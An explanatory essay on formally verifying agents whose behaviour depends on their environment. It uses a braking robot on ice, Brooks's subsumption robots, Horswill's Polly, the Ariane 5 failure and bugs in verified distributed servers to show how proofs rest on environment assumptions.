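# Verifying safety when an agent's behaviour depends on its environment

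## What a safety guarantee covers when an agent acts on its surroundings

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers have applied it to microchips, operating systems, aircraft software and, more recently, neural networks. For safety, a proof has a large advantage over a test because it covers every case within its scope, whereas a test covers only the cases that someone ran. But an agent (a program, robot, aircraft system or learned model that acts) changes its environment, which is everything outside it that its actions affect and that its inputs come from, including people and other agents. The environment then changes what the agent senses, and so what it does next. A proof about the program alone doesn't cover how the environment responds to the agent, and that response can start an accident.

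### The closed loop

The circuit is a closed loop: agent and environment taken together, each one's output being the other's input. To study the agent "open loop" is to study it by itself. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, modelled the two as coupled dynamical systems, that is, as two sets of quantities that change over time, where the rule for each set depends on the other. Jaeger (2020), in *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"*, credits the idea to Beer and, before him, to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby in 1952, and writes it as a pair of equations. With *a* for the agent's state and *e* for the environment's, they are:

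da/dt = f(a, O(e))

de/dt = g(e, C(a))

O(e) is what the agent observes of the environment, and C(a) is the action it takes. So the agent's state changes with what it observes, and the environment's state changes with what the agent does. The two equations must be solved together, because each depends on the state that the other describes.

For programs, which work in steps, *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the model that is easier to follow. The agent's state determines its action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a sensor reading, the agent uses the reading to update its own state, and the cycle repeats. The environment's state may include the agent's own position. This is convenient for robots, because the control program can be treated as the agent and the wheels as part of the environment.

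Behaviour "emerges from the coupling" in this sense: it is a property of the agent and its environment together, and can't be determined from either alone. Beer writes that the interaction of the two is "in general jointly responsible for the agent's behavior". Anyone who has both equations can in principle work out what happens. In *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013) simulated two small robots that heard each other's sound. Each robot's neural network had fewer than three variables, and a theorem rules out chaotic behaviour in any smooth, self-contained system that small. Once the robots interacted, however, the activity in their networks became chaotic. A proof that one network is never chaotic in isolation would therefore be correct, but it would not apply to the robot while it interacts with the other.

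### A robot on a dry road and on ice

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s. Its program measures the gap every 0.1 s, applies the brakes the first time it measures a gap of 10 m or less, and keeps them on. The program is the agent, and the environment's state is the gap and the robot's speed *v*. The gap shrinks at rate *v*, which stays at 10 m/s until the brakes come on and then falls at a braking rate *b*.

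A robot that brakes from speed *v* with deceleration *b* travels v²/(2b) before it stops. On a dry road *b* might be 8 m/s², so at 10 m/s the robot needs 100/16 = 6.25 m to stop. It can travel another metre between two checks, so it needs at most 7.25 m in total. It has 10 m, so it stops with at least 2.75 m to spare.

On ice, *b* might be 2 m/s², so the braking distance is 25 m and the robot needs up to 26 m to stop. It still brakes at the same point as before, so it hits the obstacle at nearly 8 m/s.

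The same program ran on the dry road and on the ice, and both times it measured the gap correctly and braked when it should have. If its specification (the exact written form of what a proof checks) is "command full braking at the first check that finds a gap of 10 m or less", then it met that specification in both runs.

### Safety properties, reachable sets and invariants

"The robot never touches the obstacle" is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens in any run. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made this precise. If a run violates a safety property, the bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and no continuation of the run can repair it. The paper distinguishes safety from liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens. A robot that never leaves its charger satisfies the safety property, but reaching a destination is a liveness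 property and needs its own proof.

One way to establish safety is to work out the reachable set, which is all the states a system can get into from its allowed starting states. Suppose the robot starts 50 m from the obstacle at full speed. On the dry road, its reachable set covers every state from there until it stops 2.75 to 3.75 m from the obstacle, and doesn't include contact. On ice, the set includes contact at 7.7 to 8 m/s.

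Exact reachable sets are hard to compute for anything much more complicated than this, so proofs commonly use an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Every state the system reaches then satisfies the invariant, so the system is safe if the invariant excludes the bad states. Virgo and colleagues express the same idea by defining a "good set" of states. The system is safe if it starts inside some smaller region of the good set and never leaves that region. The good set and the smaller region both consist of pairs, each made up of an agent state and an environment state. A designer decides which pairs count as good, so the good set can't be determined by measuring the robot.

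For the braking robot the natural invariant is

v²/(2b) ≤ gap

or, in words, the robot can always still stop in the space it has. (With equality it stops just as it touches.) There are two cases to check. While the robot brakes, the gap shrinks at rate *v*, and a line of calculus shows that v²/(2b) shrinks at rate *v* as well, so whatever margin there was remains. While it cruises, a check that finds more than 10 m guarantees more than 9 m at the next check, and on the dry road 9 m is more than the 6.25 m it needs. The invariant holds throughout.

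On ice the second case fails. The left-hand side is 25 m, so the robot breaks the invariant when the gap drops below 25 m. After that, braking cannot prevent the collision, and the program doesn't start braking until about a second and a half later.

The proof works exactly when the braking distance is at most 9 m, which requires a braking rate *b* of at least about 5.6 m/s². This minimum is an environment assumption, a condition the surroundings must meet for the guarantee to hold. The program contains the figures 10 m and 0.1 s, but *b* appears only in the environment's equation. The braking rate depends on the road and the tyres, so inspecting the code cannot establish it.

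### Four kinds of guarantee

A **code-level guarantee** is a proof that a program meets its specification for all inputs the specification allows. The proof assumes that the machine running the program works correctly and that the specification is suitable. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core, or kernel, whose developers proved that its code meets an abstract specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct, the hardware must work to its specification, and no other device may overwrite the kernel's memory. The document adds that some assumptions about the physical world always remain, and people have to check them by other means. *The Proof*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the verification, cautions that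 formal proofs establish exactly what someone stated, which may not be what they wanted.

Code-level proof is so effective for ordinary software because these lists are short. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contrasts ordinary software, whose correctness is relative to a fixed, known model of a machine, with robots and other AI systems, which operate in environments that their designers know only partly. A code-level proof for the braking robot would assume that the processor works correctly and would not account for ice.

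A **model-level guarantee** concerns only the inputs and outputs of a learned model, such as a neural network. Suppose a network replaces the robot's distance check and decides from camera images when to brake. Someone might prove that no small change to a given image alters the network's decision. Such a proof covers a defined region of inputs, and it assumes that the camera will deliver inputs from that region and that the right output at each moment will result in a safe drive. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) distinguishes what one can prove about a self-driving car from what one can prove about the network inside it.

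Researchers disagree about whether a guarantee for a single component is worth much effort. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) doubted that anyone could write an exact specification for a component that tells humans from other objects, and thought it might be unnecessary. They preferred to require that the whole vehicle keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This requirement is easy to write down and doesn't mention the neural network, but it applies to the closed loop of vehicle and surroundings, so proving it means modelling the traffic.

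A **closed-loop guarantee** is a proof about the agent together with an environment model, the mathematical description of the surroundings. It ranges over every run that the model permits. The robot invariant above is a toy version of a proof by Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. They studied an existing navigation algorithm that considers only speeds and curves from which the robot can still stop in time. Other researchers had already verified that a C program implements this algorithm, but had argued only informally, with pen and paper, about how the robot would then move. Mitsch and colleagues proved the missing part, treating robot and obstacles as a hybrid system, one that mixes discrete decisions with continuous motion. For a stationary obstacle their robot may accelerate only if the distance exceeds

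v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where *A* is its greatest acceleration and ε the longest time between decisions. With *A* at zero and ε at 0.1 s, this is 7.25 m on the dry road and 26 m on the ice, the same figures as before.

Their theorem holds for every positive braking rate *b*. On a real robot, someone has to choose the value, and they suggest using either the minimum specification of the brakes or the rate achievable on the current terrain. These two values can differ a lot when the ground is icy.

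If obstacles can move, the guarantee must also assume a top speed for them. Someone running at the robot at 3 m/s covers about 4 m in the time the robot may take to stop. This raises the required gap to 11.3 m, so the 10 m rule fails even on a dry road. The safety property has to change too, because no robot can guarantee that nobody will run into it. For this case, Mitsch and colleagues proved that no collision happens while the robot itself is moving.

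A closed-loop guarantee holds only if the real surroundings stay within the model. Mitsch and colleagues point out that verification can show that a model contains no error of the specified kind, but not that the model is realistic. People usually write environment models by hand, and *Sciduction (2012)* notes that verifiers can miss bugs when the model is wrong. One remedy is to make the model permit more than the real environment will ever do, which works well for hardware and device drivers. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues expected this approach to produce so many false alarms that the verification would be useless, and they doubted that anyone could list all the relevant variables. It also has a drawback in the small example, where a robot designed for ice everywhere brakes at 26 m and, on a dry road, stops nearly 19 m short of the obstacle.

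**Enforcement at run time** leaves part of the safety checking until the agent acts. A runtime monitor watches the system and reports or acts when a condition fails. It may hand control to a simple, trusted fallback controller. Alternatively, a shield computed in advance from a model of the environment may block a learning agent's unsafe actions before they take effect. The guarantee covers the current run, as far as the sensors can show it. It depends on the sensors being right, the alarm coming early enough, and the fallback working from whatever state the system is in by then.

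It is hard for a monitor to act early enough. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, the bad thing cannot be repaired once it happens, so the monitor has to detect something that comes before it, such as the loss of the invariant. But the invariant contains *b*, the braking deceleration, and a monitor that measures this directly gets its first reading when the brakes come on, 10 m from the obstacle. On ice, the robot needed 25 m to stop. The monitor would have to estimate the grip earlier, perhaps from a light touch of the brakes, and slow the robot in time. At 6 m/s, the unchanged program needs at most 9.6 m to stop on ice, which is within the 10 m available.

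Seshia and colleagues made it a design principle that engineers should extract from a proof the assumptions it depends on about the environment, in a form the system can check efficiently while it runs. Ideally these would be the weakest assumptions that still suffice for the proof, but a stronger one may be preferable if a sensor can test it or a human operator can understand it. Their early work extracted such assumptions only in simple cases. If nobody extracts them, an assumption can fail unnoticed until an accident, as it does for the robot on ice, whose program has no code that could report a fault.

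When someone calls an agent provably safe, it is useful to ask what they proved, which part of the loop the proof covers, what it assumes about the environment, and who would notice if that assumption failed.

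## Brooks's layered robots and the office building that Polly relied on

The braking robot in the previous section depends on one fact about the road that isn't in its program. Working robots depend on many such facts. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, began building robots that had no central description of their surroundings. A few years later Ian Horswill, in the same laboratory, tried to write down the facts that one such robot depended on.

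Earlier mobile robots did hold a description of the world. Shakey, from the late 1960s, sensed the world, built a geometric model of it, planned a path inside the model and carried it out. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) observed that such a planner could ignore the actual world. The designers helped by partly engineering the surroundings and keeping them almost static. Even so, Stanford's Cart robot ran so slowly that the sun moved during a run, and the moving shadows upset its estimate of its own position.

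Brooks wanted robots that could run in ordinary rooms while people walked around and moved the furniture. His robots checked their sensors continuously instead of consulting a model of the room. This made them faster, but without a model, a reader had nowhere to look up what the designer had assumed about the room.

### The subsumption architecture

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided a robot's controller by behaviour, rather than the usual division by function, with one part for sensing, another for planning and so on. Level 0 keeps the robot from touching anything. Level 1 makes it wander, and level 2 makes it head for distant places that look reachable. Further levels, which he had not yet built, would make maps and reason about objects. He defined each level as an informal specification of what the robot should do in every environment it will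 meet. These specifications are very broad in scope but too loose for any proof to check.

Each level is a layer of small finite-state machines, each with a short, fixed list of states. A machine changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The machines send one another short messages over fixed wires. They share no memory and don't acknowledge what they receive, so messages often get lost. A higher layer acts on a lower one by tapping into its wires. It can inhibit an output, which blocks messages there for a set time, or suppress an input, which blocks the usual messages and substitutes its own. The lower layer keeps running and regains control as soon as the higher one stops sending messages. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because higher layers subsume the roles of lower ones.

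The first robot of this kind, Allen, had a ring of twelve sonars. In level 0, one machine treated every echo as a force pushing the robot away, which weakened with the square of the distance, and added up the forces. Another machine moved the robot away when the total grew large, and a third stopped it if something stood directly ahead. Level 1 chose a new heading every ten seconds or so, adjusted it to avoid obstacles, and suppressed level 0's steering command.

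Allen hit nothing over several hours. But Brooks added that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly", and that a fast enough object or a very cluttered room might cause a collision. Like the braking robot, Allen depended on a limit on how fast obstacles could move, and the people in the laboratory kept within that limit by taking care to move slowly.

### How Genghis walks

Genghis was a six-legged robot about 35 cm long and weighing about 1 kg. In *A Robot that Walks*, Brooks (1989) described its controller machine by machine, so readers can follow how it produces walking. Each leg has one motor that swings it back and forth and another that lifts it. The simplest version of the controller that makes the robot walk has 32 machines, five for each leg and two for the whole body.

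One of the two shared machines is a timer. Every 1.2 seconds it sends a signal to three of the legs, and a machine in each of those legs responds by lifting the leg. Another machine in the same leg detects that the leg is up and swings it forward. The second shared machine adds up the swing angles of all six legs and issues commands that bring the total back toward zero. With three legs forward the total is too high, so it sends all six legs the same command to move back slightly. The raised legs don't receive the command, because their own forward swing suppresses it. Only the three legs on the ground swing back, and since their feet grip the floor, the body moves forward. The raised legs then come down, and the timer signals the other three.

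No machine in this network contains a command to move the body forward. The shared machine corrects a sum of angles, and this moves the body forward because the feet grip the ground. If someone held the robot in the air, its legs would make the same movements but the robot would stay where it was.

This version walked over rough ground but pitched and rolled badly, so Brooks added machines that measured the load on each leg's lifting motor and raised the leg a little when the load was too high. On a flat course with one obstacle 5 cm high, the standard deviation of the pitch readings fell from 3.6 to 2.3. But when the robot tipped steeply, the legs at the lower end carried more of the weight, so the new machines raised them, which made that end sag and tipped the robot further. Each machine was working as intended. The fault arose from the way gravity and the robot's body linked their effects,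 so an engineer who examined the machines one at a time, ignoring the robot's weight, would not have found it. Brooks fixed it by adding two more machines that blocked the load response during steep pitching, and the standard deviation fell to 1.9.

Two further additions made the robot, Genghis, follow a person who walked slowly. One set of machines blocked the leg-lifting signals unless infrared sensors had just detected movement. Another machine shortened the backward swing of the legs on the side of the movement, which turned the robot towards it. None of the messages to the legs referred to a person or to following.

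Herbert, which collected soda cans and was the second robot in this style after Allen, even used the physical world to pass messages between its parts. The part that found a can drove the robot up to it and stopped, but sent no signal to the arm. The arm's machines monitored the wheels and began reaching when they stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could also hand the robot a can. Brooks valued this design because it let the robot take advantage of lucky accidents and adapt to changes. But because the parts communicated through the world, a list of Herbert's internal signals doesn't show how they affected one another.

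Brooks credited the underlying idea to Herbert Simon, who had written in 1969 about an ant walking along a beach. Simon argued that the complexity of the ant's behaviour reflects the complexity of the beach more than anything inside the ant, and he speculated that the same might be true of people. A simple ant is easy to describe completely, which helps anyone who wants a guarantee about its behaviour, but they can't predict where it will go without also knowing the beach. It's also easy to overestimate a simple agent. Brooks noted that his robot Herbert appeared to plan paths and build maps when it did neither. Someone who believed it had maps would expect it to cope in places where it couldn't.

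Brooks acknowledged that the method came without guarantees. One of the open problems he listed was "convergence", which means showing that a robot is certain to follow a wall without getting lost, given stated starting conditions and limits on the world. That would be a closed-loop guarantee. Another was "coherence", which requires that behaviours running at the same time don't interfere so badly that none of them works.

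### Polly and its habitat

Horswill's *Polly* (1993) describes a robot of the same name that gave tours of the seventh floor of MIT's AI laboratory. Polly roamed the corridors until someone approached, then offered a tour and asked the visitor to accept by waving a foot, because its camera captured only legs and feet. Its program consisted of parallel processes with fixed links between them, in the style of Brooks. The program had fewer than a thousand lines, not counting device drivers and data structures, and updated every motor command fifteen times a second from a 64-by-48-pixel image.

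Polly needed so little computation because the office building made its job easy. To explain exactly how, Horswill defined an agent's habitat, in *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment*, as the set of environments in which the agent works. He also defined two mechanisms as conditionally equivalent given a constraint C if they behave equivalently in every environment that satisfies C, though they may differ in other environments.

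These definitions allow a derivation. Start from a general mechanism *g* and replace one part at a time with something cheaper, noting at each replacement the constraint under which behaviour stays the same. If the steps need constraints C₁ to Cₙ and end in the specialised mechanism *s*, then

H(s) ⊇ H(g) ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

where H stands for habitat. In words, *s* works at least wherever *g* works and all the constraints hold. It may also work elsewhere, since a constraint can be stricter than necessary.

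### From stereo vision to a carpet finder

Polly has to turn towards the side with more free floor. Stereo vision is a general way to find free floor. Two cameras photograph the scene. A program matches features such as edges between the two images and uses the shift in each feature's position to calculate its distance. The program then marks the floor beneath each feature, and any unmarked floor is free.

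Stereo is less general than it looks. The laboratory's carpet looked plain from a distance and had no features to match, so a stereo program has to assume that the surface is smooth and flat. If the surface dropped away sharply, the program could miss it.

The derivation begins with the task. Polly only compares the distances on its left and right, so it doesn't need them in metres. Any quantity that always increases with distance gives the same answer, and using one in place of distance requires no constraint on the environment.

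Height in the image is such a quantity if the floor is flat and the obstacles rest on it. Points further away on a flat floor appear higher in the image, so the distance to an obstacle can be read from the lowest point at which it appears. Horswill called these conditions the ground-plane constraint, which also requires that no obstacle stick out beyond the area where it touches the floor, so a pyramid balanced on its point would violate it. Suppose the camera is 50 cm above the floor and a shelf juts out 1 m ahead, 25 cm up, with nothing underneath. A straight line from the lens past the edge of the shelf meets the floor 2 m away, so the program would report twice as much room as the robot has.

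The remaining task is to decide which pixels show floor and which show obstacles. In general this is at least as hard as measuring distance, but a simple texture detector can do it if the carpet is plain and the obstacles are not. The exact condition, called the background-texture constraint, is that the floor has only markings finer than some limit, every obstacle has coarser ones, nothing is closer to the camera than a set distance, and the light is even. A filter that responds only to coarse markings will then pick out the obstacles. The carpet's markings look even finer from farther away or at a slant, so they stay outside the filter's range.

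The three versions of the mechanism are:

stereo depth → mark positions on the floor

separate obstacles from floor → measure height in each column of the image

detect edges → measure height in each column of the image

Polly runs the last of these. It scans each column from the bottom up until it meets an edge, and the number of pixels it has passed measures the free floor in that direction. It can also detect obstacles without texture, as long as they are lighter or darker than the carpet and wholly in view, because their outlines produce edges.

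Horswill remarked that the flatness of the floor would not appear in the source code of either the stereo program or the carpet finder, "except, perhaps, as a comment". The same is true of the plain carpet and of obstacles resting on the floor. Like the braking rate on ice, these are facts about the environment that the code does not contain. A proof about the code could establish that the program correctly finds the lowest edge in every column, but it would still hold in a building where that edge is a stripe in the carpet rather than an obstacle.

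The derivation makes each assumption explicit and links it to the step that uses it. The texture constraint, for example, is needed only to separate obstacles from floor, so in a building with a patterned carpet of a distinctive colour, an engineer could replace the edge detector with a colour detector and leave the rest of the system unchanged.

The guarantee is still relative, and Horswill did not prove that Polly never hits anything. The analysis shows that Polly's vision does as well as stereo under the stated constraints, which tells us where Polly works only if we know where the stereo robot works. This part of the analysis also treats the world as a set of still scenes. Horswill also reported that the measure that takes less computation leads to the same steering when the robot balances the space on its left and right, but this result requires a simplified model of the steering motor.

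### What went wrong, and whether the constraints predict it

By 1993 Polly's low-level navigation had run for hundreds of hours, and Horswill considered Polly one of the best-tested robots of its day. He also published an unusually candid list of its failures.

He tried the corridor-following code on floors from the third to the ninth, and it worked on all but the ninth. The floor there was very shiny, and the robot braked for reflections of the ceiling lights. It also braked for strong shadows, and where carpets of different colours met, it could mistake the border for an obstacle. All three errors are predictable from the texture constraint, because in each case the image of the floor contains an edge that doesn't belong to an object. Anyone who knew the constraint could have predicted the trouble on the ninth floor by looking at it.

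We can't tell from the constraint alone how often a breach will matter. Shadows in an office break the requirement of even light every day, but most were too diffuse to trigger the edge detector, so the robot carried on. Horswill dealt with carpet borders by having the program recognise a border when the robot approached it head-on and ignore horizontal lines there. In principle, this could also make the robot miss the level front edge of a low box.

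All of these errors make the robot stop when it could have gone on, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. A test at Brown University showed a more worrying error. In some areas the line between floor and wall was too faint for the edge detector, and the robot treats a wall with no detected edge as open floor. This also violates the texture constraint, which requires obstacles to have visible markings. Violations of the same constraint can therefore cause safe or unsafe errors, and a designer who has written the constraint down can at least ask which are more likely in a given building.

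Recognising places was the weakest part of the system. Polly identified most landmarks from simple features such as a left turn or a wall, but it identified the kitchen by comparing the camera's view with a stored picture. It recognised the kitchen in all ten trials going east and in eight of ten going west. After someone moved the water bottles in the kitchen doorway, recognition going west failed completely. Horswill stated that the method assumes a chair in the stored picture will stay in the same place and orientation forever, and moving the bottles broke that assumption. People move things in a working office, so no one could expect the assumption to hold there for long.

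Polly also missed landmarks when a person stood in front of them, and this often happened just after it had picked up a visitor. The robot's job was to attract people, which made the problem more likely. It would not appear in tests with an empty corridor.

### Two modules that steered against each other

The worst navigation failure was of a different kind. Polly's navigator has no map of routes. At each intersection, it compares the robot's position on the grid of corridors with the goal's position and turns to reduce the difference. Horswill derived this method from a conventional path planner by assuming that the building is a network of corridors, that the corridors form a grid, and that the goal is an intersection.

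To prove that such a method reaches the goal, he uses a progress function, a number that is zero only at the goal and that every step reduces by at least some fixed amount. On a grid, it can be the number of blocks left to travel east or west plus the number left to travel north or south. Since the number can't fall forever, the robot must arrive. This proves liveness, but it doesn't prove that the robot is safe on the way.

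The proof requires the robot's estimate of its position to be correct. Horswill described what could happen if it was wrong. Suppose the robot is at the western edge of the building, but its place-recognition system reports that it is east of its goal. The navigator tries to send it west, but it can't go any further. Another module, the "unwedger", turns the robot whenever it has failed to move for two seconds. The navigator then turns it back, and the cycle repeats.

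Each module is reasonable on its own, and the building still meets every constraint on floors, carpets and corridors. A mistake in perception starts the trouble, but it persists because of how the modules interact, which the constraints don't cover. The policy that Horswill analysed contains the navigator and the corridor follower but not the unwedger, so his derivation could not have revealed the conflict. This is a failure of what Brooks called coherence. Horswill proposed that the place-recognition system should detect when it is lost and stop the navigator until it has found its position again. This amounts to a runtime monitor, which he had not yet built.

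Interaction between modules helped at least as often as it hurt. If the program misjudged the direction of the corridor, the process that balances left and right distances compensated, and the speed-control process prevented a collision in the meantime. These corrections partly explain why the robot could run laps for over an hour without a navigation fault. But they depend on the modules erring at different times, and a reflection on a shiny floor produces false edges for every process that relies on the edge detector at the same time.

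### Proving what an internal state says about the world

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling worked in the other direction, from a description of the environment to the machine. *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) set out what came to be called the situated-automata approach. They defined knowledge by the correlation between the machine's state and the state of its environment. A machine in a given internal state knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation in which the machine could be in that state. Earlier researchers had often defined a machine's knowledge as the sentences it stores or can infer.

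By this definition, a single bit can carry knowledge. Suppose a circuit like Polly's turns a bit on when an edge appears low in the middle of the image. If the possible environments are all flat, evenly lit buildings with plain carpet, the bit is on only when an obstacle is near, so the robot knows that there is one. If the possible environments also include a building with a shiny floor, the bit may be on with nothing in the way. Although the circuit is the same, the robot then no longer knows anything about obstacles from that bit, even in the carpeted buildings.

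Rosenschein and Kaelbling modelled both the agent and its environment as finite-state machines, and could generate the agent's program from a description of the environment and the desired behaviour. According to Horswill, the formalism became the basis of a programming language that was used to run a real robot. Rosenschein later found a way to generate machines from a set of logical statements about how the environment changes. Unlike Brooks's robots, these machines come with a proof that their internal states correlate with the environment.

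The proof requires a formal description of the agent's environment, and Horswill thought that designers rarely have a complete one, except for simple virtual worlds. Any errors in the description also carry over into the proof. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, examined the same notion of knowledge and showed that its properties depend "crucially, and in subtle ways" on what one assumes about the system. A finite-state description is also coarse for a robot with momentum. Proofs that include continuous motion came later, and the aircraft system ACAS X shows what they require.

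### Brooks's case for testing in the real world

Brooks trusted physical experiments more than descriptions. He argued that a simulated robot meets only the difficulties its designer thought of, whereas a physical robot meets every difficulty its environment presents. Problems that seemed important on paper often turned out not to arise, and details of sensing and movement that had seemed trivial became major obstacles. His laboratory therefore had a rule to test each robot, from the first day, in the most complex environment it was eventually meant to work in.

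This rule protects well against a wrong model, since it uses none, but not against a change of building. Brooks conceded in a footnote that a physical environment can also be simplified for a robot's benefit, and that this kind of self-deception may be very hard to detect. Horswill's explanation was that designers may unconsciously choose test data that fit their hidden assumptions. Nobody had altered the seventh floor for Polly, but its plain carpet suited the robot. Running Polly there for another hundred hours would have shown almost nothing about how it would perform on the ninth floor.

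*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, accepted the need for real environments but not for robots. It proposed operating systems and databases as test beds, because software experiments cost less and take less specialised skill. That makes it easier to test an agent in many different environments, though someone still has to decide which differences between them might matter.

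## Correct software in new surroundings, from Ariane 5 to verified servers

Polly's program worked on the seventh floor but had trouble on the ninth, where the carpet ended and a shiny floor began. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine, for a similar reason. Part of its guidance software had worked well on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew differently. The engineers had tested and reviewed this software but had not proved it correct. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, still gives enough detail to work out what a proof of the code would have done.

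### The software from Ariane 4

An inertial reference unit used laser gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure which way the rocket pointed and how it moved. It sent these data to the main on-board computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running alongside it as a standby.

Before launch, each unit has to align itself by working out which way is down and which way is north. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers still kept the alignment function running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. If the countdown stopped in its last seconds, this gave the ground equipment time to take back control, and they could restart the countdown quickly instead of waiting at least 45 minutes for a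 new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software. On Ariane 5 it ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

One of the function's results was a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The program calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it into a 16-bit signed integer, which has a much smaller range and can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Converting a number outside that range raised an exception, the program's signal that an operation had failed.

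The designers had analysed every operation that might raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four of them. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity, and because they reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

On Ariane 4 their conclusion was true, because the rocket's path in the first 40 seconds keeps the horizontal bias within the limit. But the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it. Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity five times as fast. As an invented example, suppose the horizontal bias peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4 and rose in proportion to horizontal velocity. That peak could triple and still fit in a signed 16-bit integer, which holds values up to 32,767, but on Ariane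 5 it would reach 50,000.

### From overflow to break-up

The conversion overflowed in the standby unit 36.7 seconds after the ignition command. The unit reported a failure, stored the details and shut down its processor, as the specification required for any exception. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit, which was running the same program and sensing the same motion, did the same.

The on-board computer could not switch to the standby, which had already stopped. The active unit was sending a diagnostic bit pattern, which the computer processed as flight data. The computer then commanded a large correction for a deviation that had not occurred. The nozzles swung to their extreme positions, the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore the boosters from the main stage. This triggered the self-destruct system, as designed. The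 alignment function would have switched itself off about ten seconds later.

Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense if the fault is a random hardware failure, because an identical backup is probably still working. It does not help against a design error, which both units share. The supplier had followed the specification.

### What a proof of the code would have shown

Suppose the engineers had tried to prove that the conversion never raises an exception. The outcome depends on which inputs the specification allows.

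If the specification allows any 64-bit number, the proof fails, because 40,000 is a counterexample. That warning would have been correct, but the designers already knew of the problem from their own analysis and had decided that such values would not occur. If the specification allows only the values that Ariane 4's trajectory can produce, the proof succeeds. It would still have been valid on the day of the accident, because it does not cover larger values. Only a specification with the values from Ariane 5's trajectory would have both made the proof fail and shown that the failure mattered.

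The project had excluded that last possibility, because its partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements and specification for the inertial units. The specification also required the processor to shut down after an exception, so a proof that the code met it would have confirmed the behaviour that led to the loss of the rocket.

A proof would still have had one real benefit. A proof tool doesn't accept "a large margin of safety" as a reason. It needs a stated condition, such as

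−32,768 ≤ horizontal bias ≤ 32,767

and the proof then carries this condition with it. The source code gave no direct justification for leaving the three variables unprotected, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the volume of documentation had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. An engineer who found the inequality at the top of the module could have compared it with the planned flight path. But someone would have had to make that comparison, because the size of the horizontal bias, like the braking robot's grip on the road, isn't in the code.

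The tests had the same gap, because engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of complete flights but replaced the inertial units with software models. They did this partly because they considered the real units fully qualified on their own. After the accident, engineers ran the real inertial software in a simulated environment with the actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way as in flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as possible. It also recommended adding trajectory data to the specifications and looking for every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values that equipment supplies.

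### Bugs in servers that had proofs

We can only speculate about what a proof would have done for Ariane 5. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined software that did have proofs. A distributed system is a group of computers that must work together even though messages may get lost and machines may crash. The study covered Verdi, Chapar and Microsoft Research's IronFleet. A program had checked every step of each system's proof, but code review and testing still revealed 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or made them return incorrect results.

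All the bugs were where the proved code met something else, either in the specification, the tools around the proof, or a layer of unproved code called the shim.

A proved program cannot send a message or write to a disk by itself, so the shim passes its requests to the operating system and brings back the replies. The proof assumes that the shim does this faithfully. Suppose a shim reads each incoming message into a space of fixed size and drops whatever doesn't fit. The server will then follow a correct protocol with a damaged message. The operating system and the network are part of a server program's environment, so this is a failed assumption about the environment.

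MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, points out that a specification may guarantee too little or too much. Its example is whether the system carries out each request at most once. Suppose a customer asks a bank's server to transfer $100. The network loses the reply, so the customer's computer sends the request again. If the specification doesn't cover repeated requests, a server that transfers $200 still satisfies it, and the proof of correctness still holds.

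The tools matter because developers rely on them to report whether a proof succeeded. If the verifier crashed but the script that ran it reported success, the developers would think the proof had succeeded when it had not.

The proofs were effective for the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs and found none, whereas their analysis of known bugs in unverified distributed systems did find some. Testing is least reliable for protocols, because a bug may appear only when messages and crashes come in an unusual order.

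Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, objected to the comparison. He argued that the verified systems should be compared with systems that developers had checked by other methods, to find which method produces the most reliable software for a given amount of resources. The objection is fair, because the study shows that proofs kept bugs out of the protocols but not whether the same effort spent on testing would have done more good. The answer depends heavily on how much effort a proof takes, and proofs have since come to take less.

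### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

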